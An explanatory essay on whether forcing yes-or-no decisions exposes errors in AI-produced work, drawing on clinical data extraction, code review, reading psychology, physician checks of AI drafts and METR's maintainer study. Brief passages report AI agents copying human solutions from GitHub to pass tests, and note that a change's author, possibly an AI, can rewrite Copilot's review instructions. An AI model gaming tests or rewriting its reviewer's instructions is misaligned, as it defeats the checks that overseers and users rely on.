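# Using yes-or-no decisions to expose hidden errors in AI-produced work

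## The claim and its five premises

AI systems write summaries, fill in data tables, label documents and produce programs, and people then build on the results. The usual check is to have somebody read the work, but readers can miss errors. One idea is that an error every reader has missed will show up once the work is used to make a yes-or-no decision. This idea contains five separate claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

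### Two hundred trials in one table

Suppose an AI system extracts data from the reports of 200 clinical trials of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks. For both the drug group and the comparison group in each trial, it records the number of patients and how many of them had a heart attack. Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health research, teaches its reviewers to collect these four numbers for this kind of outcome. The resulting table holds 800 numbers. Reviewers already use AI for this sort of work, enough that Cochrane and three other organisations in the field issued a joint position statement in 2025. Under that statement, the human reviewers remain responsible for the result.

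A doctor then reads a report on the drug that draws on the table. Separately, a rule pools the table's 200 trials into a single risk ratio, which is the risk of a heart attack with the drug divided by the risk without it. The rule approves the drug if the ratio is below 0.9 and rejects it otherwise. The US medicines regulator, the FDA, does not decide this way. Jim Smith, who directs its Office of New Drug Policy, said on the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that "there is no set formula" for weighing benefits against risks. The rule is a simplification, useful because anyone can work out what it will do with a given table.

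One possible error is to swap events and non-events, which Cochrane's handbook notes can change a risk ratio substantially. A practice table in the training slides provides an example. In that table, 17 of 68 people in a caffeine group had a headache, against 9 of 64 in a decaf group. The risks are 25% and 14%, and the ratio is 1.78. If the AI system takes its counts from the neighbouring column, it enters the people who had no headache, 51 of 68 and 55 of 64, and the ratio drops to 0.87. The wrong counts look plausible because they are whole numbers, smaller than their groups, and from the right page of the right trial. Yet if the rule were applied to this trial alone, with headaches standing in for heart attacks, the error would turn a rejection into an approval.

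The table is an artifact, a piece of work that an AI system produces and others use. The stage that makes it is upstream, and any stage that uses it is downstream. The doctor and the rule are both consumers, meaning any person, program or model that takes the artifact as input. The doctor reads in context, which means she takes in the material with background knowledge and surrounding text, and she can put the report down without concluding anything. The rule makes a decision-forcing use of the artifact, because it must return one of a few definite answers based on it.

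An error surfaces when someone notices its effect and can trace it to the artifact. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues describe the earlier steps in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which distinguishes faults, errors and failures. In the drug example, the mix-up of two columns is the fault, the wrong count in the table is the error, and the approval of a drug that does not work is the failure. An error can sit in a system for years without causing a failure, or cause a failure that nobody notices, and in either case it has not surfaced.

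To notice a wrong approval, somebody needs a way to tell that it is wrong. Software testers call this an oracle, a term that dates back to William Howden's work in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour in the system under test. The term can also be used outside software. For the drug table, an oracle could be a second team that extracts data from the same trials by hand, or the health of the patients who take the drug after its approval.

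Barr and colleagues also describe an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer and which nobody has except in trivial cases. A real oracle is unsound if it passes something wrong, as the second team would if it copied the same wrong column, and incomplete if it rejects something right. Many oracles also give no verdict on some inputs. A program that crashes on an impossible entry, such as 70 heart attacks among 68 patients, has in effect flagged that row, but it processes 51 of 68 normally and so gives no verdict on it. Where nothing better exists, the oracle is a person who knows roughly what the answer should look like.

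### Machine, context and commitment

Unlike the doctor, the rule is a machine, has no context, and must commit to an answer. If the rule exposed an error that the doctor had overlooked, the comparison could not show which of these three differences was responsible. In practice, the differences can occur separately, which is easiest to see in code review.

On GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, a reviewer can respond to a proposed change in one of three ways. "Comment" leaves general feedback, "Approve" signals that the change is ready to merge, and "Request changes" signals that its author has something to fix first. The reviewer may have read the same lines with the same knowledge of the project in every case, but choosing "Approve" or "Request changes" also requires deciding whether the change is ready to merge.

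GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, reviews code too, and it has context of a sort. GitHub's documentation describes files in which a team can explain which patterns in its code are intentional and which parts need closer scrutiny, and Copilot takes these in when it reviews. By default it leaves only a "Comment". Since September 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators have been able to let it submit approvals that count towards a project's required sign-offs. Flipping that setting leaves the machine and its context as they were and changes only what hangs on the answer. (Even with the setting off, every review includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. So Copilot gives a verdict either way, but with approvals off a person decides what to do with it.)

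In evidence synthesis, consumers can have much less context. *Working with a new kind of team* (Noel-Storr, 2019) describes Cochrane Crowd, a platform where volunteers see a publication's title and abstract and must classify it as a randomised trial (one that assigns patients to treatments by chance), a reject, or "Unsure". Their training consists of 20 practice records. Choosing "Unsure" sends the record to a more senior screener, so a volunteer can hand the decision on instead of fully committing to an answer.

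A program does a version of the same job. Cochrane's *RCT classifier example* explains how a classifier gives each record a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to describe a randomised trial. The score becomes a decision only when someone adds a cut-off. In the example, records scoring 10 or more go to the review authors and the rest go to the volunteers. Cochrane's *Screen4Me*, a screening service for review teams, combines the classifier and the volunteers in one workflow.

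| Consumer | Machine? | Has context? | Must commit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor reading the drug report | No | Yes | No |
| Code reviewer who accepts or rejects a change | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cochrane Crowd volunteer | No | Little | Yes, unless "Unsure" |
| Copilot with approvals off | Yes | Yes | Gives a verdict that binds nobody |
| Copilot with approvals on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cochrane's classifier, score only | Yes | Little | No |
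| Drug-approval rule | Yes | No | Yes |

It matters in practice why yes-or-no decisions expose errors. If it is because the voter has to commit, a hospital could ask the doctor to vote on the drug and still draw on her knowledge. If it is because the voter lacks context, the doctor's vote will add little, because she will still interpret "51 of 68" using what she already knows about headaches. If it is because the machine reads the table literally, any program that computes something from the table might do as well as one that returns a yes or a no.

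Missing context both helps and hinders exposing errors. A consumer without context cannot quietly correct a wrong count, so the error carries through to the answer, but it also has no way to detect that the answer is odd. The approval rule is therefore likely to turn a bad table into a bad decision without flagging the problem.

### The argument

With the terms fixed, the argument for the idea runs through five premises.

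1. Readers in context overlook or silently repair errors that matter. This is false if careful readers catch and report most of the serious errors themselves, which would leave decisions little to expose.
2. A consumer that must answer yes or no gives a different answer when its input is wrong. The premise fails wherever the right input and the wrong one land on the same side of the line.
3. Someone recognises the different answer as wrong. Without an oracle nobody will, because a mistaken approval looks just like a sound one.
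4. Someone can trace the fault to the artifact. That becomes impossible if the table, the rule and the trials themselves are equally good suspects and nobody kept the records that would separate them.
5. All this still holds for consumers built for checking, and when producers adapt to them. It stops holding if the purpose-built question touches only a small part of the artifact, or if the producer learns to get that question right and leaves the rest as it was.

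The first premise covers both overlooking an error and mentally repairing it. A doctor overlooks the error if she never looks at the headache row. She repairs it if she sees "51 of 68", remembers that headaches were the rarer outcome in that trial, and carries on as if the figure were 17. She then understands the result correctly, but the table is still wrong for whoever uses it next. She may make the repair so quickly that she could not report it if asked.

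A fair test has to define "errors that matter" before anyone runs the rule. The definition could include, for example, any count that would mislead a reviewer about the size of the drug's effect. If an error mattered only when it changed the decision, the second premise would be true by definition, and the argument would not cover errors that left this decision unchanged but might spoil another.

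The second premise is therefore an open question, as a small change to the headache example shows. Cochrane's handbook notes that a trial report does not always make clear whether its totals cover the whole sample or only the people whose outcome was measured. If 80 people joined the caffeine group, 68 of them had their headaches recorded, and the AI system enters 80, the risk in that group falls from 25% to about 21% and the ratio from 1.78 to 1.51. The table is wrong and the estimate is off by a good margin, but the rule still rejects. The classifier's cut-off works the same way. A record that should score 90 but gets 15 still goes to the authors, while one that should score 10 but gets 9 goes to the volunteers instead. A decision flip is a change in a yes-or-no output caused by an upstream error. Whether one occurs depends on how close the correct value was to the threshold as well as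 on the size of the error.

Flipping, recognising and tracing form a chain, and a missed error surfaces only if it gets through all of it. Write *f* for the chance that such an error flips the decision, *r* for the chance that someone then recognises the flipped answer as wrong, and *t* for the chance that someone who has recognised it traces it to the artifact. The share of missed errors that surface is

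*f* × *r* × *t*.

If each of the three chances were one half, an invented figure, one missed error in eight would surface. Decisions could therefore expose few missed errors even when each chance is fairly good. Whether that is enough depends on the conclusion. A single good case is enough to establish that decisions sometimes expose errors that readers missed. Relying on decisions as a check requires the product of the three chances to be reasonably high, and some idea of how high it is.

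Recognition and tracing can each fail even when the oracle is as good as a patient's health. Smith gave an example on the FDA podcast. The agency had approved natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, on promising trial results. A few months later, two patients on the drug developed a life-threatening brain infection that had not appeared in the trials, and the company withdrew the drug. The infections cast doubt on the FDA's "yes", but a search for copying errors in a table of the trial results would have found nothing, because the infection was missing from the results themselves. After a further review, the FDA stood by its decision despite the alarming outcome. It concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks and let the drug back on the market with new safeguards.

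The premise about purpose-built checks is different because it concerns whether *f*, *r* and *t* stay the same once people start to depend on the checks. The approval rule existed to decide about a drug, and whoever made the table may not have known of it. But a producer can learn about a check that exists to catch errors, and can sometimes influence it. Copilot's reviews are a small example. GitHub's documentation explains that Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, not from the established code the change would join. GitHub presents this as a convenience, since a team can try out new instructions before merging them. It also means that whoever writes the change, a person or another AI system, can rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same submission.

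## What readers miss and what they catch

The first premise is that people reading in context overlook errors that matter or silently correct them. Psychologists have studied both habits for decades, mostly with single sentences, and their experiments suggest which errors a competent reader is likely to miss. The best evidence against the premise comes from software, where experienced reviewers reject a good deal of code that has already passed its tests.

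### Silent repair

Taken literally, "The mother gave the candle the daughter" means that the candle received the daughter. People often understand it to mean that the daughter received the candle, as *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* notes in its review of several earlier experiments. People also mix up who bit whom when they read "The dog was bitten by the man".

One explanation, the noisy-channel account, starts from the fact that messages often arrive damaged. Speakers slip, cafés are loud and attention wanders, so a sensible reader treats the words in front of her as evidence of what the writer meant. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* sets the account out as a form of Bayes' rule:

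*P*(intended | perceived) ∝ *P*(perceived | intended) × *P*(intended)

The left side is the probability that the writer intended a particular sentence, given the one the reader perceived. It is proportional to the chance that the intended sentence would turn into the perceived one, multiplied by the chance that anyone would intend it. In the candle example, dropping the word "to" turns an ordinary sentence into the strange one. Mothers also give candles to daughters far more often than they give daughters to candles, so the ordinary sentence is more likely to be what the writer intended.

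The same calculation works for the doctor who sees "51 of 68" in the headache row. Suppose she believes that a trial like this one is 200 times as likely to produce 17 headaches as 51, and that people filling in such tables copy from the wrong column once in every 100 rows. (Both figures are invented.) The possibility that the trial had 17 headaches and someone copied the wrong column has a weight of 200 × 0.01, or 2. The possibility that it really had 51 has a weight of 1 × 0.99, so the repair is about twice as likely to be right. If she expects a wrong column only once in 10,000 rows, the weight of the repair falls to 0.02 and she believes the 51.

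Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) tested four predictions of this account in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* and found support for all of them. Readers lean towards a plausible meaning, especially when it is only a small edit away from the actual words. They treat missing words differently from extra ones, because a missing word must be one of the few in the sentence, while an extra one could be any word in the language. They mentally correct sentences more often when they expect more noise, and less often when strange meanings are common.

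If this carries over to AI-written summaries, readers are most likely to mentally correct errors that are one word or one digit away from something sensible. It also complicates the usual advice to warn reviewers that AI systems make mistakes, because a warned reader expects more errors and so has more reason to replace a mistake with the sensible meaning as she reads. She may also report the mistake, but the account gives no reason to expect that.

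Researchers still disagree about when the misreading happens. Some think people build the wrong meaning as they read. Others think people understand the sentence correctly but go wrong afterwards, while working out an answer to the experimenter's question. If the second group is right, asking for an answer could itself cause some misreadings.

### The Moses illusion

A reader who repairs an error at least ends up with the right idea, but in the Moses illusion, people answer a question without noticing that it contains an error. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", people usually answer "two", even if they know that the Ark was Noah's.

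Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this illusion in 1981. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), they told participants that some questions might be distorted and unanswerable. Participants had the relevant knowledge but still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. That percentage comes from only four distorted questions, but dozens of later experiments have also produced the illusion. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis, tabulates two decades of them.

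For readers to miss a wrong name, it has to resemble the right one. When Erickson and Mattson used Nixon instead of Moses in the question about the Ark, the illusion disappeared. In a 1990 Dutch experiment that Büttner lists, people fell for 29% of the distorted statements when the false name was closely related to the true one, and 16% when the relation was weaker. Reder and Cleeremans proposed that people compare only parts of a sentence with what they remember, and answer once enough of it matches. Moses apparently matches Noah closely enough because both are bearded biblical patriarchs.

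Context also affects whether readers notice an error. In 1993, Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of a crash. When the crash involved a plane, between 26% and 46% noticed the problem, depending on how the question was worded. When it involved a bicycle, between 73% and 93% did. People seem to have checked the word "survivors" less closely when burials fit the story better, as they do with a plane crash. In another version, which asked where to bury "the surviving dead", only 23% objected. Background knowledge makes the doctor a useful reader of the drug report, but here it seems to have made the error easier to miss.

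Text that is easy to read may have a similar effect. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* describes two experiments in which people read questions in either a clear or a hard-to-read font. With the hard-to-read font, they caught more of the misleading questions but answered fewer of the sound ones correctly. AI systems generally write smoothly, which might make their errors harder to catch, although the experiments tested fonts rather than prose style.

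### Making people answer

Participants in these experiments have to give an answer, and some still miss the error, so having to commit to an answer does not guarantee that they will notice it. But it might help, and one early result seems to suggest that it does. In their second experiment, Erickson and Mattson replaced the questions with statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", which participants had to mark true or false. The illusion rate fell by about half, to 26.5%.

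But the new format also moved Moses to the front of the sentence. A 1988 French-language experiment by Brédart and Modolo kept the true-or-false format and changed only the emphasis. According to Büttner's table, people missed the error in 9.2% of the distorted statements when the sentence drew attention to the false name, with an opening such as "It was Moses who". They missed it in 34.1%, nearly four times as many, when the sentence drew attention to another word.

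People also do worse when they have to use a text while checking it. In 1996, Kamas, Reder and Ayers asked one group only to watch for distorted questions and another to answer the questions as well. The first group was right 62% of the time and the second 40%. According to Büttner's table, the difference may come partly from bias. Someone who becomes more willing to call any question faulty will catch more bad ones without getting better at telling them from good ones.

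People miss some errors even when asked directly about the wording. In a Dutch experiment from 1997, van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans asked people to decide whether each question was accurately phrased. Participants missed 18.3% of the distortions when the instructions stressed accuracy, and 32.9% when the instructions balanced accuracy against speed.

In four experiments with a total of 914 people, Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether an easier way to object, or a reason to care, would help. Participants saw 40 questions, half of them distorted, and had to choose one of four responses to each before continuing. The options were the usual answer (such as "two"), a plainly wrong answer, "can't say" (correct for distorted questions), and "don't know" (to skip the question). In the first experiment, 98 students still gave the usual answer to 49% of the distorted questions. They also answered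 "can't say" to about two of the 20 undistorted questions.

The second experiment changed "can't say" to "This question can't be answered in this form" and afterwards tested whether participants knew the relevant facts. The illusion rate was 52% even for questions where they knew the facts.

In the last two experiments, some participants gained 30 cents for each correct response and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. Across both experiments, they fell for an average of 7.78 of the 20 distorted questions, compared with 8.92 for people who had no money at stake. They had mostly become more willing to skip questions, and their number of correct answers did not rise. Speckmann and Unkelbach calculated that they had paid about €4 per person to prevent one wrong answer. A skip is better than a false "two", but it doesn't identify what is wrong with the question. The "Unsure" button on Cochrane Crowd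 has the same weakness, although there a more senior screener takes another look.

The wording of the question therefore matters a good deal when the hospital asks its doctor to vote on the drug. "Should we approve it?" makes her commit to an answer that depends on the table while her attention is on the drug. The experiments with sentences suggest that she would catch more errors if she had to commit to an answer about the table itself, such as "Is the headache count in this row correct?" But somebody would have to ask this about all 800 numbers or know in advance which ones to suspect.

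### Doctors and AI-drafted replies

Answering trivia questions differs greatly from professional work, and a doctor answering a patient has more at stake than 30 cents. AI has given researchers a new way to study this kind of checking. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that human evaluators misjudged the output of models trained on human feedback. Later studies have examined professionals who check AI-written text at work.

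Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to handle 18 patient messages in a simulation. Each message came with an AI-generated draft reply, which the physician could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one corrected all four, according to the PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

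At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each flawed draft. According to another summary, from the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 missed each error, and physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. If so, in at least a fifth of cases a physician edited a flawed draft but left the error in. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

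These physicians had context and had to commit to a decision. Deciding whether a particular reply was fit to send was also a narrower question than a vote on a drug. They still missed most of the errors with the flawed text in front of them. The experiment had no group that only read the drafts, so it cannot show whether having to send them helped a little, made no difference or did harm. Four flawed drafts are also too few to say much about which errors physicians miss.

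A simulation can make checking look worse than it is in practice, because real clinicians may ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. A clinician who discards a draft also discards any errors in it, but it is impossible to tell from the study's audit logs whether the clinician noticed any. Physicians who do edit AI drafts may spend longer on them than they would spend writing replies themselves, according to an analysis of 146,000 patient-portal conversations described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

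Human review has done much better elsewhere in medicine. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that turn speech into clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. One possible reason is that a clinician who checks a note of her own words can compare it with her memory of what she said, whereas a physician who reads a fluent reply to a patient may have to look for something to check it against. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. For example, an AI-drafted reply can leave out a warning without containing any incorrect statement.

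### Code that passes its tests

The evidence so far favours the premise, but it covers only the errors that readers miss. One objection is that readers also catch errors that a pass-or-fail check lets through. If so, replacing a reader with such a check would expose some errors but miss others that the reader would have caught.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this on code in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a code change to solve each problem, and an automated grader runs tests on the change and passes or fails it. METR recruited four active maintainers, who look after a project and decide which changes go into it. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 changes for 95 of the problems, written by three earlier Claude models, Claude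 4.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5.

The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub and accepted each one or asked for revisions, much as they normally would. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the code. They could not run the tests, because the changes belonged to old versions of the projects, but METR told them the changes had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI-written code.

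Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the same projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, and METR used that figure as its baseline. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for instance, METR divided 34 by 68 to give the model a score of 50%. It didn't adjust the grader's scores, because every human-written change had passed the tests. After the adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the grader. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the grader, even allowing for their inconsistency.

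These maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged, so a maintainer's "no" is weak evidence of a serious error. On average, they rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections probably concerned minor issues. But some of those changes may have had real faults that the original reviewers overlooked. To the extent that they did, dividing by the 68% baseline makes the AI-written code look better than it is.

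METR also used a looser measure than the accept-or-reject decision, counting a change as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. The models' scores were again about half of those from the grader, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to maintainers being fussy at the last step.

For the first premise, the reasons for rejection matter more than the size of the gap. METR asked maintainers to choose between poor code quality, damage to other code in the project, and a failure of core functionality (the change did not properly solve the problem or had bugs). Poor quality includes wordy code and departures from a project's standards. These may slow the project down later, but a clumsy function that returns the right number will not mislead anyone who uses that number. The other two categories are errors by almost any definition, and the tests had missed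 them. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as tracing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing changes. With Claude 4 Opus, fewer of the problems were failed tests and more were poor quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on quality. GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Claude models.

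The maintainers also looked at 31 changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. They would have accepted a failing change for only one of the 27 problems. This is weak evidence because METR did not choose the changes at random, but it gives no sign that maintainers regularly accepted code that the tests had rightly rejected.

METR lists many limits to its study, which used one benchmark and one set-up for running the agents. Each agent had a single attempt and couldn't respond to feedback as a human programmer normally would, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Maintainers might have recognised old human-written changes from their own projects. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and one of the researchers, Joel Becker, has pointed out that rapid progress closes even large gaps quickly. METR also found that the maintainers' scores were rising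 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, but this result depended on which models METR included, and METR calls it only weak evidence.

The maintainers and the grader both had to return a yes or a no, so the study does not compare reading with deciding either. The maintainers also had context, including knowledge of the project's standards, the code around the change and what the person who reported the problem had wanted. The gap is therefore evidence that context helps people decide. A maintainer who read the same code without having to accept or reject it might have spotted just as much.

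METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study from the previous year, looks more closely at what tests leave out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests that the original human programmers had written. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of those four still failed on core functionality, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or faulty documentation. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed.

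In several runs, the agent had found the human programmer's solution on GitHub. METR excluded these runs, then checked all the others on the same tasks by hand and found a few more. A test cannot expose this kind of problem because a copied solution returns the same results as an original one, so somebody had to read the record of what the agent had done.

### Reading code against running it

Software researchers were comparing readers with tests long before AI wrote any code. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, gave 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students a set of small programs with known faults. There were four programs and 34 faults in all, some of them original mistakes and some that the researchers had planted. Each participant examined three programs, using a different method on each:

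- **Code reading.** The participant worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these into an account of the whole, and compared that account with the specification.
- **Functional testing.** The participant chose inputs on the basis of the specification, ran the program and looked for outputs that did not match.
- **Structural testing.** The participant chose inputs that would make every statement in the program run at least once, and only afterwards received the specification to compare with the results.

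Among the professionals, reading found 1.24 more faults per program than functional and structural testing did on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.75. It also found more faults per hour. The conditions hardly favoured reading, since the professionals had mainly used functional testing in their jobs and the programs contained no comments. The students' results were less clear. In one group, reading and functional testing found about the same number of faults, and both found more than structural testing. In the other group, the methods did not differ.

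The methods also found different kinds of faults. Reading found more interface faults, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, for example by passing it the wrong argument. Functional testing found more control faults, which send the program down the wrong path for some inputs. For example, an incorrect condition in an "if" statement can look harmless on the page but produce an obviously wrong result when someone runs the program with an input that triggers it.

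Participants who ran a program still had to spot the wrong outputs, so Basili and Selby counted the faults that a tester's inputs made observable separately from the faults the tester reported. In the argument's terms, making a fault observable is close to a flip, while reporting it also requires recognition. Code readers also gave the most accurate estimates of the share of faults they had found, and functional testers gave the least accurate. A tester who has seen many correct outputs may have little idea of what the untried inputs would have produced.

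Someone who reads code in this way has to commit to a statement about each small piece before comparing the result with the specification, which makes a plausible error much harder to overlook. The doctor reading her drug report does not do this, so the finding is not evidence that ordinary reading works as well. The programs were also small enough for one person to work through in a session, and readers had a written specification to check them against. Few people who receive an AI-written summary have anything similar to check it against.

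### Which errors each method finds

Readers are best at catching errors that conflict with something they know and have reason to think about. Maintainers could object to code that damaged another part of a project because they knew the project, and code readers found faults where parts connected because their method made them work out how the parts fitted together. In the drug table, an expert might notice that one of the 200 trials tested a different drug, or that two reports describe the same patients, whereas the approval rule would still calculate a ratio in either case.

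Readers are worse at catching errors that fit their surroundings. They can miss a nearly correct name, a missing warning, or a count from the neighbouring column, and higher stakes do not seem to help them much. A program that runs on the artifact, such as the approval rule, cannot fill in what the text should have said, as a reader might.

The first premise therefore applies to fewer kinds of error than its wording suggests. It is most plausible for small, believable mistakes in material that looks familiar, and weakest where expert readers check work against standards they know well. Yes-or-no decisions add the most when the mistake is small and believable but still large enough to change the answer. Omissions are harder to catch with either method, because a reader may not notice that something is missing, and the approval rule will pool the trials whether it is given 199 or all 200.

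## How new uses expose defects in existing data

The second premise is that a consumer that must answer yes or no gives a different answer when its input is wrong. Much of the relevant experience comes from outside AI. Companies, hospitals and laboratories have long put old data to new uses, and they have sometimes found defects that earlier users never noticed or had tolerated. People produced nearly all of this data, so the lessons apply to AI-produced work only to the extent that AI systems make similar mistakes.

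### Fitness for use

In the 1990s, firms that wanted better data mostly tried to make them more accurate. In *Beyond accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) asked people who used data at work which attributes of good data mattered to them. They sent a list of 118 attributes to 1,500 graduates of a US business programme, and 355 returned usable answers. Respondents rated accuracy the most important, but they also gave 99 of the 118 attributes an average rating at or above the middle of the scale.

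Wang and Strong sorted the results into four categories. Data can be good in their own right (accurate, for instance), suitable for the task (complete and recent enough), clearly presented, and easy to access. They defined data quality as fitness for use by the people who consume the data. The UK government takes a similar view in *The Government Data Quality Framework*, noting that the quality someone needs depends on the purpose.

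By this definition, the same data can be good for one use and bad for another. Wang and Strong mention a large manufacturer that had given the same customer many different customer numbers. Any one of those numbers may have been adequate for shipping an order. The problem appeared when the company wanted all its sales to a single customer and could not retrieve them.

### Orr's feedback loop

Ken Orr, a software consultant, went further and argued that use is what keeps data correct in the first place. In *Data Quality and Systems Theory* (1998), he defined data quality as the agreement between the data in an information system and the same data in the real world. He then treated the system as part of a feedback loop. For a customer's address, the loop runs like this:

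1. A company records the address.
2. The customer moves, and the record becomes wrong without anyone touching it.
3. The company uses the record to send a bill.
4. The bill comes back, or the customer rings to ask where it is.
5. Someone compares the complaint with the record and corrects it.

If the company never sends anything to that address, the last two steps never happen, and its records become less accurate as more customers move. Orr concluded from this that unused data cannot stay correct for long, that quality depends more on how people use data than on how they collect them, and that data will end up no better than their most demanding use requires. Suppose a shop uses dates of birth only to check that its customers are adults. A date that is three years out will usually do no harm there, and the error may go unnoticed until an insurer needs the date to price a policy.

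Orr reasoned from control systems and general experience, and did not measure whether records that people use contain fewer errors than records they leave alone. Even when people use a record, the loop corrects an error only if somebody feels its effect and a person who can change the record hears about it. Billing meets both conditions for some errors, because customers complain about overcharges. They have much less reason to report undercharges, so a firm could consult its billing records every day and still keep errors in its customers' favour for years.

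Addresses go out of date, but the results of a finished clinical trial rarely change, so most errors in an AI-written table of trials will have been there from the start. A returned bill reveals a wrong address, but if nobody acts on the table, nobody will get similar feedback about its errors.

### Medical records outside the clinic

Seven years before Orr's article, van der Lei's *Use and Abuse of Computer-Stored Medical Records* (1991) proposed a rule that seems to conflict with it: data shall be used only for the purpose for which they were collected. According to Peek and Rodrigues's *Three controversies in health data science* (2018), van der Lei was worried that people would misinterpret health data outside their original context.

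They give several examples of how this happens. In one study of primary care, some physicians updated a patient's list of medical problems at 5% of visits and others at 60%. A doctor who knows her colleagues' habits can allow for this, whereas a program that counts diagnoses across the whole clinic will treat a neglected list and a careful one alike. Elsewhere, diagnosis codes changed over time, and analysts mistook the change for a rise in heart attacks. Rounded times in another set of records ruled out a sound comparison of two emergency teams. Even a harmless-looking requirement, such as at least one blood pressure reading per patient, tilts a sample towards people who are older and sicker. (Records that decide a payment have a further problem, since whoever fills them in may have a reason to reach the threshold.)

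Only the rounded times stopped anyone from drawing a conclusion. The diagnosis codes led to a believable but false conclusion, and someone had to suspect it before the error could be found. Customers tell a billing department about its errors, but usually nobody does this for a researcher working with a million old records. A new use can therefore turn a harmless quirk into a wrong answer without exposing it, causing a decision flip that nobody notices.

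Missing documentation makes this worse. Keller, Korkmaz and colleagues (2017) note in *The Evolution of Data Quality* that administrative data used outside their original function come with little or no documentation of their coverage, bias and gaps. The people who worked with the data every day may have known these things without writing them down.

Few researchers could follow van der Lei's rule, though. Peek and Rodrigues describe a study that linked the health records of 10.9 million Australians to cancer and death registers. Cancer was 24% more common among people who had received a CT scan. Some of them may have been scanned because of a cancer not yet diagnosed, so the figure could overstate the effect of the scans, but that effect would have been hard to study in an ordinary trial.

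### Cancer findings that had to support a drug

A drug company, for example, must decide whether to spend heavily on a new approach to treating cancer, and the case for doing so often starts with a published experiment on cells or animals.

*Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) describes how scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen tried to confirm published findings before building on them. Over about ten years, they tested 53 "landmark" papers and confirmed the findings of six, or 11%. They expected some failures because they had deliberately picked papers that reported something completely new. When a finding did not hold up, they tried to contact the original researchers, exchange materials with them and repeat the work under their direction, occasionally in the original laboratory.

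Bayer, a German drug company, had similar trouble. The heads of 23 of its laboratories reported on 67 projects, most of them in cancer. The published data fully matched Bayer's in-house findings in only about 20–25% of the projects. In almost two thirds, inconsistencies considerably delayed the project or, more often, ended it. Begley and Ellis point out that Amgen may have tested some of the same papers, so the two companies' results may not be fully independent.

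Other scientists had been using these findings all along, at least in the sense of citing them. Begley and Ellis counted the citations:

| Journal impact factor | Papers tested | Average citations, not reproduced | Average citations, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 | 21 | 248 | 231 |
| 5 to 19 | 32 | 169 | 13 |

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because one paper with 1,909 citations accounts for more than a third of the average of 169, and Amgen reproduced only a handful of papers in that group. The safer conclusion is that citation had not visibly weeded out the weaker findings. Some of them had given rise to whole fields, with hundreds of later papers that expanded on the original claim without testing it. Errington, Iorns and colleagues (2014), in *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*, describe a widespread belief that research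 which builds on a finding has also reproduced it, but note that scientists rarely perform or publish direct replications.

This complicates Orr's idea that use keeps data correct. A citation is a use, but a paper can cite a finding without its conclusions depending on whether the finding is true. A drug programme is a stricter test because the effect has to occur again in somebody else's laboratory.

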